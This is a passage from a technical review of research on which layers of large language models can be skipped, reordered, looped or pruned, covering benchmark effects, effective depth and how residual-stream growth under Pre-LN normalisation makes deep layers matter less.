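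Sun and colleagues left the first and last layers in place and changed a growing number of layers between them. They tested the altered models on science questions (ARC), common-sense completion (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K), pronoun resolution (WinoGrande) and word prediction (LAMBADA), then took the median score, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

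| Change | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | all run on the same input; their averaged output goes back in as input, for three rounds |
| Random order | they run one after another in a shuffled order |
| Reverse order | they run from last to first |
| Parallel | all run once on the same input, and the average goes on to the final layers |
| Skip | none of them runs |
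| Middle repeat | copies of the centre layer replace all of them |

Shuffling or even reversing the middle layers worked better than removing them, so a middle layer can still add something useful when its input comes from a layer it never followed in training. Random order probably works better than reverse order because it keeps about half of all pairs of layers in their original relative order, while reverse order keeps none.

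The parallel versions are harder to interpret. Suppose M layers run on the same hidden state h and the model averages the results:

average of (h + f₁(h)), …, (h + f_M(h)) = h + (f₁(h) + … + f_M(h)) / M

Averaging the updates from M layers reduces each one to 1/M of its normal size. Sun and colleagues found that several rounds worked better than one, and that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to M. One possible explanation is their earlier suggestion that some layers contribute only after others have added the right material, as a painter of wheels needs to see a car first. Another is that M rounds would bring the updates back to about their full size. Testing a version that adds the updates without dividing by M would separate the two explanations.

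Replacing the middle layers with copies of one layer ("middle repeat") quickly brought the model down to guessing. This shows that the middle layers don't all compute the same function, though not how different they are. If they did, the copies would have changed nothing. The model did worse with the copies than with the middle layers removed, so much of the harm must come from applying the same update repeatedly. With the copies, Sun and colleagues saw the hidden states drift apart, and their variance explode in the last two layers.

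Scores on the tasks that need several steps of reasoning, GSM8K and ARC, fell fastest under most of the changes, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande held up better. When layers ran in parallel, every benchmark except GSM8K degraded gradually. In one GSM8K answer, a model with a handful of its middle layers in parallel set up the right calculation for three pairs of shorts at $16.50 each, but gave the total as 50.50 instead of 49.50. It made similar mistakes on the trousers and shoes in the same answer. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that arithmetic needs layers to build on each other, while choosing a plausible sentence ending mostly does not.

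How far this generalises depends on the model. When Sun and colleagues skipped the same share of layers in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, scores fell in much the same way. Mistral 7B behaved like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially when its layers were reordered. Published tests don't show how a frontier model would respond.

Sun and colleagues also compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the layers form a few groups: the first layer alone, the next three, a long middle, and the last one or two. In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the final group is always a single layer. Relative depth is a misleading way to locate that group, because one layer is a twelfth of a 12-layer model but a thirty-sixth of a 36-layer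 one.

### What a missing layer changes further on

Deleting a layer can affect the output directly, because what the layer adds is missing, or indirectly, because later layers compute something different. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) separates these two effects. Most of its results come from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and by default from only ten GSM8K problems, though the main tests were repeated on other Llama and Qwen models.

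They first measured the intact model, dividing the length of each layer's update by the length of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. Some of the drop could come from the stream growing longer with depth, since an update of fixed length is a smaller fraction of a longer vector.

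The direction of the updates changes at about the same place. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing features already in the stream, a positive value that it is strengthening them, and a value near zero that it is adding new ones. After the first few layers, the similarity is negative for most of the first half of the model and positive for the second half. They warn that if a layer erases one feature while adding another, this measure will show only the erasure.

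Next, they skipped one layer s and measured how much each later layer l changed. If u(l) is what layer l normally adds and u′(l) what it adds when s is missing, then

change = ‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that layer l does exactly what it did before, and 1 means that the change is as large as the layer's whole contribution. They took the largest value over all tokens and problems, on the grounds that the model might need some late layers only rarely.

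Skipping a layer in the first half changed many later layers a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less but affected the model's output about as much. So the late layers matter for predicting the next token, but each seems to adjust the prediction without much use of the others' adjustments. This would also explain why swapping neighbouring late layers does so little harm.

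A further test skipped a layer only for tokens up to some position in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, except for some layers at the very top, so later tokens depend little on what most late layers compute for earlier tokens.

This is also evidence for a border near the middle, and it doesn't rely on the output matrix. But the text was the same in both runs, whereas when a model writes freely, a late layer that changes one token can change everything the model writes afterwards. The test also removes only what these layers normally add. A steering vector can add something to the stream that these layers never would, and later tokens might respond to it.

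### Do harder problems use more layers?

A layer can only use results that earlier layers have already computed. If a model answers a question with several dependent steps in its head, the later steps have to happen in later layers, so harder questions should push the work deeper. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e(l) on later positions:

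d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

In a three-layer model, d is 1.75 if the layers' effects are 2, 1 and 1 in order, and 2.25 if they are 1, 1 and 2. They computed d for maths problems of rising difficulty (the MATH dataset) and for questions that chain a known number of facts (MQuAKE), with 20 random examples per level. The value of d did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

Csordás and colleagues also tested single examples in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by replacing one token's hidden state at one layer with an average hidden state that carries no particular information. If this changes the answer, the model was still using that token at that depth. In a multi-step sum, every token mattered until about the middle layer, and the tokens needed for later steps did not matter at deeper layers than the others. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but the second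 half of the layers again contributed little. The researchers conclude that the model isn't composing intermediate results.

That conclusion seems too strong. In Anthropic's arithmetic experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results appeared one after another in the later layers. Opus 4.5 may compute differently from Llama, but both of these tests could also miss such a sequence. Once the last position has gathered the numbers it needs, erasing the original tokens has no effect, even if the last position is still computing. The depth score also misses this computation because it measures only effects on later positions. The skipping test that includes the current token would detect it, and showed little interaction among late layers, but that test did not compare easy problems with hard ones.

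Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a synthetic maths dataset, and these models used deeper layers for later steps, so the architecture doesn't seem to prevent this. The effect was stronger when training covered only the answers rather than the questions as well, possibly because the model then uses no capacity to guess unpredictable questions. However, they inspected only four examples, and fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of data did not produce this change in most examples.

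Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, a workshop paper, extended the tests to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. "Effective depth" is the number of layers that make a substantial difference to later computation, and Hu and colleagues estimate it in three ways:

- the layer at which the average cosine similarity between updates and stream turns from negative to positive
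- the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer at which more than 30% of the logit lens's top five tokens match the model's final top five.

They compared base models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, the effective depth as a share of all layers was:

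| Model size (layers) | Cosine changes sign: base / long-reasoning | KL halved: base / long-reasoning | Top-five overlap: base / long-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (28) | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7B (28) | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 14B (48) | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32B (64) | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

Training for long reasoning has almost no effect on the share, apart from two odd cells. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they write more steps, rather than because they compute more deeply for each token. The share also stays roughly constant as models grow, though it rises slightly under two of the criteria. The two smaller "base" models are versions specialised for maths, so the models in this comparison differ in more than size.

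The three criteria give different counts of surplus layers. The 32B base model has 17 layers beyond its effective depth by the first criterion and four by the third. The criteria mark where the updates start to strengthen what is already in the stream, or where the logit lens starts to resemble the output. None of them involves removing a layer, so the layers after that point can still matter. The 0.07 in the table puts the effective depth of a 28-layer model at its second layer, which is almost certainly a quirk of the threshold. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, particularly the two based on the logit lens.

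Harder tasks did not clearly use more depth either. Hu and colleagues found little difference between HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of difficult maths-competition problems. One small exception is that in all four models trained to follow instructions, the cosine changes sign three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. But the change comes no later on the much harder AIME problems than on GSM8K, so this looks more like a difference between maths and everyday prose than an effect of difficulty.

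If effective depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, a deeper model may be doing the same computation in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training a linear map from every layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to every layer of the 14-billion-parameter one, to predict the larger model's hidden states. Predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth. This supports using relative depth to compare models, at least within the Qwen2.5 family, but they tested only one pair of models. A map between early and late layers would also be hard to learn in any case, because every model starts from the current token and ends with a prediction.

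Among 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones generally scored higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for other aspects of scale. Late layers may therefore be useful even if they mostly refine the output probabilities.

### Running layers twice

If layers refine a prediction in small steps, running some of them again might refine it further. Lad and colleagues tested this by doubling each layer in a block of five, giving an order such as 4-5-5-6-6-7-7-8 and so on. Doubling layers in the second half of the network made the output distribution more concentrated. That alone isn't an improvement, since a model can be more confident and still wrong. But they also report better benchmark scores for repeats at 80 to 90% of the depth, and illustrate this with three small Qwen 2.5 models on HellaSwag.

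Sun and colleagues ran layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 two or three times, and every version scored below the original model.

In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) repeated blocks of consecutive layers instead of single layers. They first tested every pair of start and end layers in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on WinoGrande, with a loop count of three. Every version did worse than the original model, and some scored close to chance. They suggest that the extra passes produce hidden states unlike any the later layers received in training.

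They then averaged the states to keep them closer to normal. If h is the hidden state after the usual pass through the block and F(h) the result of another pass, the model continues with

½·h + ½·F(h)

With more passes, the method averages over all the states so far. One variant gives the original state a fixed weight, and another weights each state by how closely it aligns with the original. Averaging makes the extra updates smaller, much as it does in the experiment where Sun and colleagues ran layers in parallel.

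With this correction, looping helped slightly. Lys and colleagues chose the best block for each model on WinoGrande and kept it for the other benchmarks. The best block was layers 10 to 13 in Gemma 2 2B, and it also lay at roughly 40 to 60% of the depth in the other models. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where Gemma 2 2B rose from 25.0% to 26.4%, with a reported error of about 1.2 points on each score. Most gains were less than one point. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. It scored far below the much smaller Gemma on MMLU's exam questions, so that test may not have run properly.

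Lys and colleagues call the gains for the Gemma models modest but consistent. As a control, they replaced the change that looping makes with random noise of the same size, which did worse than looping and often worse than the original model. So the extra passes may well do something useful, but the effect is too small to show that the middle is a special place to add computation. The evidence on location conflicts, since Lad and colleagues saw their benefit near the end of the network. Lad and colleagues doubled single layers without averaging, while Lys and colleagues looped whole blocks, which did not help at any depth without averaging. The two teams also used different models and benchmarks, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

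## Removing blocks of layers and testing what the model can still do

Engineers delete layers to make a model cheaper and faster to run. Pruning studies remove a quarter or even half of a model's layers at once and test the remaining model on benchmarks. The belief that deep layers are dispensable comes largely from two such studies published in 2024. Later studies tested a wider range of tasks and found that deep layers are dispensable for far fewer of them than it first seemed.

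### Finding layers that barely change the hidden state

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank layers by a score called Block Influence. It is one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden state that enters a layer and the one that leaves it:

BI(l) = 1 − average of h(l−1)·h(l) / (‖h(l−1)‖ ‖h(l)‖)

The average is over the tokens of unlabelled text, in this case books. A layer that leaves the direction of the hidden state unchanged scores 0. Men and colleagues delete the layers with the lowest scores, wherever they are in the model, and do not retrain the model.

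Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, look instead for one run of n consecutive layers to cut out. They compare the hidden state before the run with the one after it, at the last token of each text, and turn the cosine similarity into an angle:

d(l, n) = arccos(cosine similarity of h(l) and h(l+n)) / π

This angular distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for two at right angles. Gromov and colleagues compute it for every possible starting layer and remove the block of layers with the smallest distance. They reason that if the hidden state barely changes across the block, the layer after the removed block still receives roughly the same input as before. They also predicted that deep layers would be safer to remove, because the disturbance passes through fewer remaining layers.

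Suppose a toy model has three layers and a hidden state of two numbers, which starts at (1, 0).

| Layer | State before | State after | Cosine similarity | Block Influence | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (4, 3) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Layer 2 triples the length of the vector but scores 0 because both measures ignore length, so either method would delete it first. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so layer 3 still adds (1, 0) after the deletion. But it now adds this to (1, 1) instead of (3, 3), and the final state is (2, 1) instead of (4, 3). If the score for "yes" is the first number and the score for "no" is 1.5 times the second, the full model outputs "no" (4 against 4.5) and the shortened one outputs "yes" (2 against 1.5). So deleting a layer that scores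 low on these measures will probably do little harm, but it can still change the model's output.

### Exam scores hold, then collapse

Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, then "healed" each one with light fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. For Llama 2, healing added less than 0.02% to the more than two trillion tokens used in its original training.

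Accuracy on MMLU's exam questions stays nearly flat as more layers are removed, then drops sharply to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The drop comes after removing 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing lets slightly more layers be removed before the drop. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, shows the same pattern.

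The drop is sudden partly because accuracy only measures whether the right option scores highest. If that option leads by 2 points and each removed layer reduces the lead by 0.15, the answer stays right for 13 removals and changes at the 14th. This explains a sudden change on one question, but the average over thousands of questions drops suddenly only if most of them fail at about the same point, which needs further explanation.

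Without healing, the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, jumps at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapses. With healing, the loss rises slowly and steadily through that point, so someone tracking only the loss would miss the collapse.

Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers, apart from the very last one. Without healing (fine-tuning after the removal), this did much worse than using angular distance to choose which run of layers to remove, but after healing the two methods gave similar results. They take this as strong evidence that fine-tuning repairs the join between the layers on either side of the gap rather than teaching the model new knowledge. The claim that layers are redundant is also weaker when the model has had some fine-tuning to adjust to their loss. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers depend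 little on each other's output, which may help explain why a whole run of them can be removed at once.

Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the parameters from Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the shortened models kept 85 to 92% of the original scores. These percentages overstate how much ability the models kept, because many of the benchmarks are multiple choice. A model that guessed at random on MMLU would keep 55% of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's score.

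Both studies found that the last layer is an exception. In Llama 2 7B, deleting it raises perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Most of the increase comes from its MLP, since deleting only the attention part gives 7.65 and deleting only the MLP gives 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works with the output matrix as part of the final step that chooses a token.

### Picking an answer and producing one

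The averages in *ShortGPT* hide very uneven results. Men and colleagues compare their method with LaCo, which merges similar layers instead of deleting them. Each method removed 27% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Exam questions (MMLU) | Summarising news articles (XSum) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Pruned by Block Influence | 44.0 | 0.7 |
| Pruned by LaCo | 26.5 | 15.6 |

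One shortened model does almost as well as the original on the exam but can no longer summarise, while the other can still summarise but is close to guessing on the exam. The same method doesn't always reduce the summary score to near zero. With a quarter of its layers removed, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 still scored 17.6 on XSum, down from 23.5.

Gromov and colleagues noticed something similar in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as they removed any layers. They suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deep layers do "higher-level" computation such as reasoning. HellaSwag fits this explanation poorly, since it asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday description. It is also a multiple-choice test, so that format alone doesn't keep scores from falling. But its options are whole sentence endings, so the model has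 to judge many tokens instead of a single letter, as in MMLU.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, compared the two formats more directly. They removed either eight attention parts or eight MLPs from Mistral 7B without retraining, leaving the other half of each affected layer in place.

| Test | Format | Full model | Without 8 attention parts | Without 8 MLPs |
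|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | pick an option | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| WinoGrande | pick an option | 78.8 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K | write a solution | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (trivia) | write an answer | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

The trivia and exam questions differ in content as well as format, so the trivia questions might need knowledge that the exam questions don't. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking the same question in both formats. But they set half of the model's individual weights to zero rather than removing layers, so their result applies to layer removal only by analogy.

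Wen and colleagues took questions in nine languages and kept those that the full model answered correctly both in its own words and from a list of four options. They then measured the dissociation rate, the share of these questions that the pruned model could still answer correctly from the list but no longer in its own words. The rate is about 28% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, ranging from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali. The overall rate is 39% for Mistral 7B and 50% for Phi-3-mini.

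When the pruned model answers incorrectly, the first token of the right answer often still ranks high among its predictions, typically third or fourth. Wen and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question and checked whether any was right. Pruning lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on this measure, compared with nine points when the model gave only its most likely answer.

The scoring may exaggerate the loss somewhat. In the paper's main example, a question about when the Azores were discovered, the full model answers "Around 1427" and the pruned model answers "the 15th century". The second answer counts as wrong because the text doesn't match, even though it is a vaguer version of the first.

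### Do errors build up as the model writes?

In a long answer, one wrong token can lead to others. If each token has a 1% chance of an error that spoils the answer, a one-token answer will be right 99% of the time, but a 200-token solution only 13% of the time. Even slight damage to each prediction could therefore sharply lower accuracy on GSM8K while barely changing it on MMLU.

He and colleagues looked for this in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with eight attention parts removed. At the first generated token, the shortened model's hidden states and predictions were close to the original's. The gap grew sharply at later tokens, when the two models were continuing different texts. This comparison used only one prompt, a short arithmetic problem about hair clips. It also doesn't separate the damage done by the missing parts from that done by earlier wrong tokens. Giving the shortened model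 the original's text at every step would separate the two.

They also explain why small changes inside the model can matter so much for the next token. Let Δz be the change that pruning makes to each token's score before the softmax, and T the temperature, a setting for how random the model's choices are. For small changes,

KL divergence ≈ variance of Δz / 2T²

where the variance weights each token by its original probability. If pruning raises every score by the same amount, the variance is 0 and the prediction stays the same. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and pruning raises one score by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2, the variance is 0.04, the KL divergence is about 0.02, and the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. So what matters is how the scores of the likely tokens move relative to each other, and two hidden states can have a cosine similarity near 1 while these scores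 change places. On multiple-choice questions, the option letters are often not among the likeliest tokens at all, and He and colleagues found that their order changes less.

Build-up can't be the whole explanation. Trivia answers are usually only a few words long, yet Mistral's score on them fell from 27.9 to 2.0. And when Gromov and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, pruning did no more harm than when the model answered directly. This second result is weaker evidence, because writing out the reasoning had already lowered the unpruned model's score from about 69% to 43%.

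The clearest counterexample comes from a test that checks only the first token of the model's answer. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted one layer at a time from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested them on 200 arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Deleting a layer near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy substantially, even though the model had not yet written anything that could cause a later mistake.

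In the same deletions, losing one layer could be enough to ruin performance on a task. Scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, dropped sharply at certain layers, whose positions varied by model and task. Summaries held up well unless the deletion made the model's writing break down in general.

Poor writing doesn't explain most of the sharp drops in scores. Llama and Qwen still wrote largely fluent text near the layers where their maths and programming scores fell. One shortened model set up a word problem about chickens correctly, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen caused many more unmatched brackets in its code. Conversely, Mistral without layer 24 rambled on after finishing its answers, but its scores didn't drop.

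Earlier single-layer tests found only small effects away from the two ends of the model, but they mostly measured how well the model predicted the next token in ordinary text or chose between given options. A layer that helps mainly with sums or brackets would have little effect on those results, since few tokens depend on either.

Removing more layers also makes summarising less robust. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Mistral's layers, the model kept less than 11% of its XSum score under every kind of fine-tuning they tried, while Gemma and Qwen kept most of theirs.

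Retraining restores some abilities more easily than others. After a quarter of its layers were removed and it was fine-tuned on answers written by the full model, Llama recovered about 90% of its scores on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests where it had to write. Much longer retraining did no better on the simple sums: Minitron, a public model made by removing half of Llama 3.1 8B's layers and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens, scored 13%, against 58% for the full model. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because Minitron lost more layers than their own models and its developers report better results after further stages of training.

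### Choosing layers by a different test

Block Influence scores each layer without reference to any task, which makes redundancy look like a fixed property of the model. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is by choosing layers to remove under two separate criteria, low perplexity on web text and a wide margin between right and wrong answers on common-sense questions. For each criterion, they used seven search methods to find seven or nine layers to remove from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models.

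The two criteria picked different layers. Perplexity favoured a continuous run in the middle-to-late part of the model, while the common-sense margin led to removals spread over more of it. With the simplest search method, Qwen3 without seven layers came out like this:

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Average perplexity on three text sets | Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.6 | 74.1% |
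| Seven layers chosen by perplexity | 25.4 | 58.9% |
| Seven layers chosen by common-sense margin | 7,165 | 55.4% |

With a perplexity of 7,165, the shortened model predicts text about as badly as if it were choosing at random among 7,165 tokens at each step. It still answers 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, well above the 37.5% that guessing would give, so multiple-choice accuracy alone is not enough to judge a shortened model.

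Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the criterion and the data used to measure it. Their evidence supports this for perplexity and for which layers are removed. It is weaker for accuracy, where changing the search method mattered about as much as changing the criterion. The two set-ups differ in both the data and the quantity measured, so we can't tell which of these causes the difference in results. Each result also comes from a single run.

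### The layer where the right answer takes the lead

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, offer an explanation for the sudden collapse. They apply the logit lens after every layer and compute a "decision margin", which is the score of the right option minus the highest score among the wrong ones, averaged over many questions:

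margin(l) = average of (score of right option − best score of a wrong option)

In the intact models, the margin stays negative through the early layers and then turns positive within a short stretch, at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3 4B. Before that point, the lens at first gives the same option for nearly every question, and its choices become more varied before they become correct.

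Shi and colleagues removed one layer at a time, recomputing Block Influence after each removal. The first layers they removed were after the switch, and accuracy fell only slightly. Once they began removing layers before the switch, accuracy collapsed and the margin stayed negative through to the output. Fine-tuning could strengthen the margin in Llama 3 8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed, but could not restore it with 13 or 14 removed.

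At the last layer, the margin is computed from the scores that decide the model's answer, so it has to end up negative when accuracy collapses. The layer at which the intact model switches is more informative, because it predicts how much pruning the model can take. Models with a later switch collapsed sooner, with a correlation of −0.96 across combinations of model and task. This would also explain why so many questions fail at once, if their answers all take the lead at about the same layer. However, the correlation rests on only three models, and results for several tasks on one model are not independent.

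The model may also work out the answer before the switch, since the logit lens can lag, as it did in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Layers before the switch could then be both finding the answer and moving it into the coordinates that the output matrix uses, and removing the layers that do either would keep the margin negative.

Comparing hidden states suggests that much of the content survives the collapse. In Llama 3 8B with half its layers removed, the average hidden state after the last remaining layer was most similar to the original model's after layer 24. At the token where the model has to choose an answer, the hidden state was most similar to the original's after layer 9. The shortened model seems to process the text almost as far as before, but without getting as far in selecting an answer.

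### Three meanings of "redundant"

When researchers call a layer redundant, they may mean any of these:

- *Geometric* redundancy: the hidden state leaves the layer pointing in nearly the same direction as it entered, so Block Influence is close to 0.
- *Functional* redundancy: deleting the layer barely changes a stated score on stated data. The same layer can be redundant for MMLU and essential for GSM8K.
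- *Informational* redundancy: the state after the layer tells us nothing about some concept that the state before it didn't already tell us.

A useful definition of the informational kind must also specify what reads the state, such as a linear probe or the later layers. Strictly speaking, only attention can add information to a position, because an MLP works on each position separately. But an MLP can make information easier to use, for example by rearranging it so that a linear probe can find it.

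In Llama 3.1 8B, layers that look redundant by cosine similarity can still be needed for solving math problems. Shrestha and colleagues removed the eight layers that cosine similarity marked as least important, and the model's GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. They then fine-tuned all the remaining weights on about 54,000 solutions that the full model had written for GSM8K training problems, but the score recovered to only 51.5%.

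A layer that adds no information isn't necessarily safe to remove either. In the yes/no toy model that illustrated the logit lens, one layer swaps the two numbers. The swap adds no information because it can be undone, but deleting that layer changes the answer.

Low Block Influence is a particularly poor guide to where to probe or steer. Suppose a hidden state has a length of 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, but only when the text contains a lie. The layer's Block Influence is then at most about 0.001, so it would be among the first layers chosen for deletion. A probe that measured the added vector's direction could still detect the lie easily, as long as the hidden state doesn't vary much along that direction for other reasons.

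A layer that isn't needed for multiple-choice questions may still be essential for the behaviour someone wants to monitor or change. Refusing a request, flattering a user or writing insecure code takes many tokens, and these studies found the greatest damage in tasks where the model writes its own answer. They didn't test refusal or flattery, so they don't show which layers either one needs. Finding out would require deleting layers and measuring the behaviour in text the model writes. A probe alone wouldn't be enough, because the half-length Llama 3 kept much of its internal content after it had stopped choosing the right answers.

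## Why many layers change the result so little

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why removing a layer from a trained model does so little harm. The norm of the residual stream may have grown so large that a single layer barely changes its direction. The layers may be averaging many rough versions of the same answer. Each layer may be refining the estimate from the layer before. Or later layers may compensate for what the removed layer would have contributed. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model, and they imply different effects for an edit made halfway through it.

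### The residual stream gets longer

Most language models normalise each part's input but not the stream itself, an arrangement called Pre-LN (pre-layer normalisation). Each part's addition therefore stays about the same size unless its weights grow, while the stream keeps accumulating additions.

Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. After l additions the stream has length √l, and the next layer turns it by arctan(1/√l).

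| Additions so far (l) | Length of the stream | Turn made by the next layer | Block Influence of that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° | 0.29 |
| 9 | 3 | 18° | 0.05 |
| 64 | 8 | 7° | 0.008 |

A pruning method that uses Block Influence would rate the layer that made the 65th addition as nearly useless, even though that addition is as long as the second. The final state contains all the additions at equal length, so removing the 65th changes it as much as removing the second. The growth of the state explains why each layer has a small share in a deep model, but not why late layers would matter less than early ones. An early layer's most likely advantage is that many later layers read what it adds.

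Later layers could in principle keep pace by learning larger weights, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, discourages them from producing the long vectors they would need.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, make the argument with derivatives. If a part adds f(Norm(x)) to its input x, the derivative of the result is

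I + f′(Norm(x))·Norm′(x)

where I is the identity matrix. Norm divides x by its size, so Norm′ shrinks as x gets longer. The second term then fades, and small changes in the input pass through almost unaltered.

One proof shows that the variance of the residual stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If it grows exponentially, there is a fixed limit on how strongly the last hidden state can respond to the first, however many layers the model has, so very deep layers must leave the signal almost unchanged. But exponential growth is only the upper limit. The proof also assumes that hidden states and weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, which describes a model better before training than after. And the model may still need a layer whose derivative is close to the identity. For example, a layer that adds the same vector to every input has a derivative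 of exactly the identity, but later layers may depend on that vector.

The experiments are more persuasive. BERT-Large, an older model, normalises after each addition instead (Post-LN). Deleting its deep layers did the most damage and deleting its early ones did little, the reverse of what happened in Llama 2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. BERT differs from these models in many other ways, so Sun, Song and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation. They found the same reversal, which *Mix-LN* (2024) had also reported.

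So the position of the normalisation affects which layers a model can do without. It is harder to tell from this test how many it can do without, because the test measured accuracy on easy science questions (ARC-Easy), where such small models score too close to chance for their accuracy to fall far. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) trained models of about the same size that scored 35 to 38%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

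### Testing the remedy

If growth is the reason deep layers change the result so little, preventing it should make them change it more. Sun, Song and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. Layer 64, for example, receives a vector an eighth of the usual size.

This does not obviously help. In the toy model, if each addition shrinks in proportion to its input, the stream has a length of about 2.2 after 64 layers and the next layer adds 0.12, which turns the stream by 3° instead of 7°. Any benefit must come from what the layers learn during training.

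In the original experiments, perplexity fell from 26.7 to 25.8 at 130 million parameters and from 17.0 to 15.7 at one billion. In the small model, deleting deep layers did more harm than before, and the variance at the last layer reached about 25 instead of 175. However, starting training with smaller MLP weights lowered the small model's perplexity to 26.0, about 70% of the improvement, while the variance still grew to as much as 175, so most of the gain didn't require limiting the variance.

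Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested the remedy independently and with much more training data, up to 400 billion tokens. It lowered the loss slightly at 360 million parameters (2.16 with the remedy, 2.18 without it) but not at 1.7 billion (1.97 with, 1.96 without). By their measures, models trained with the remedy used their late layers less than ordinary Pre-LN models did, and their predictions settled at earlier layers.

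They also trained models that started with a few layers, adding more during training by inserting copies of middle layers. These models use ordinary Pre-LN, but their late layers do more than those of conventionally trained models. On a variable-tracking task, the conventionally trained 1.7-billion-parameter model reached nearly its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Late layers can therefore contribute substantially under Pre-LN, and how much they contribute also depends on how the model is trained.

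Srivastava and Kanan go further and deny that growth is a fault. Normalisation includes a learned multiplier for each number in the vector, and in 16 pretrained models they found that these multipliers change systematically with depth. Their own method builds this in, with a schedule that turns down what each layer reads and turns up what it writes. At 1.3 billion parameters the results were:

| Method | Variance of the final stream, relative to Pre-LN | Perplexity on LAMBADA word prediction |
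|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1 | 21.0 |
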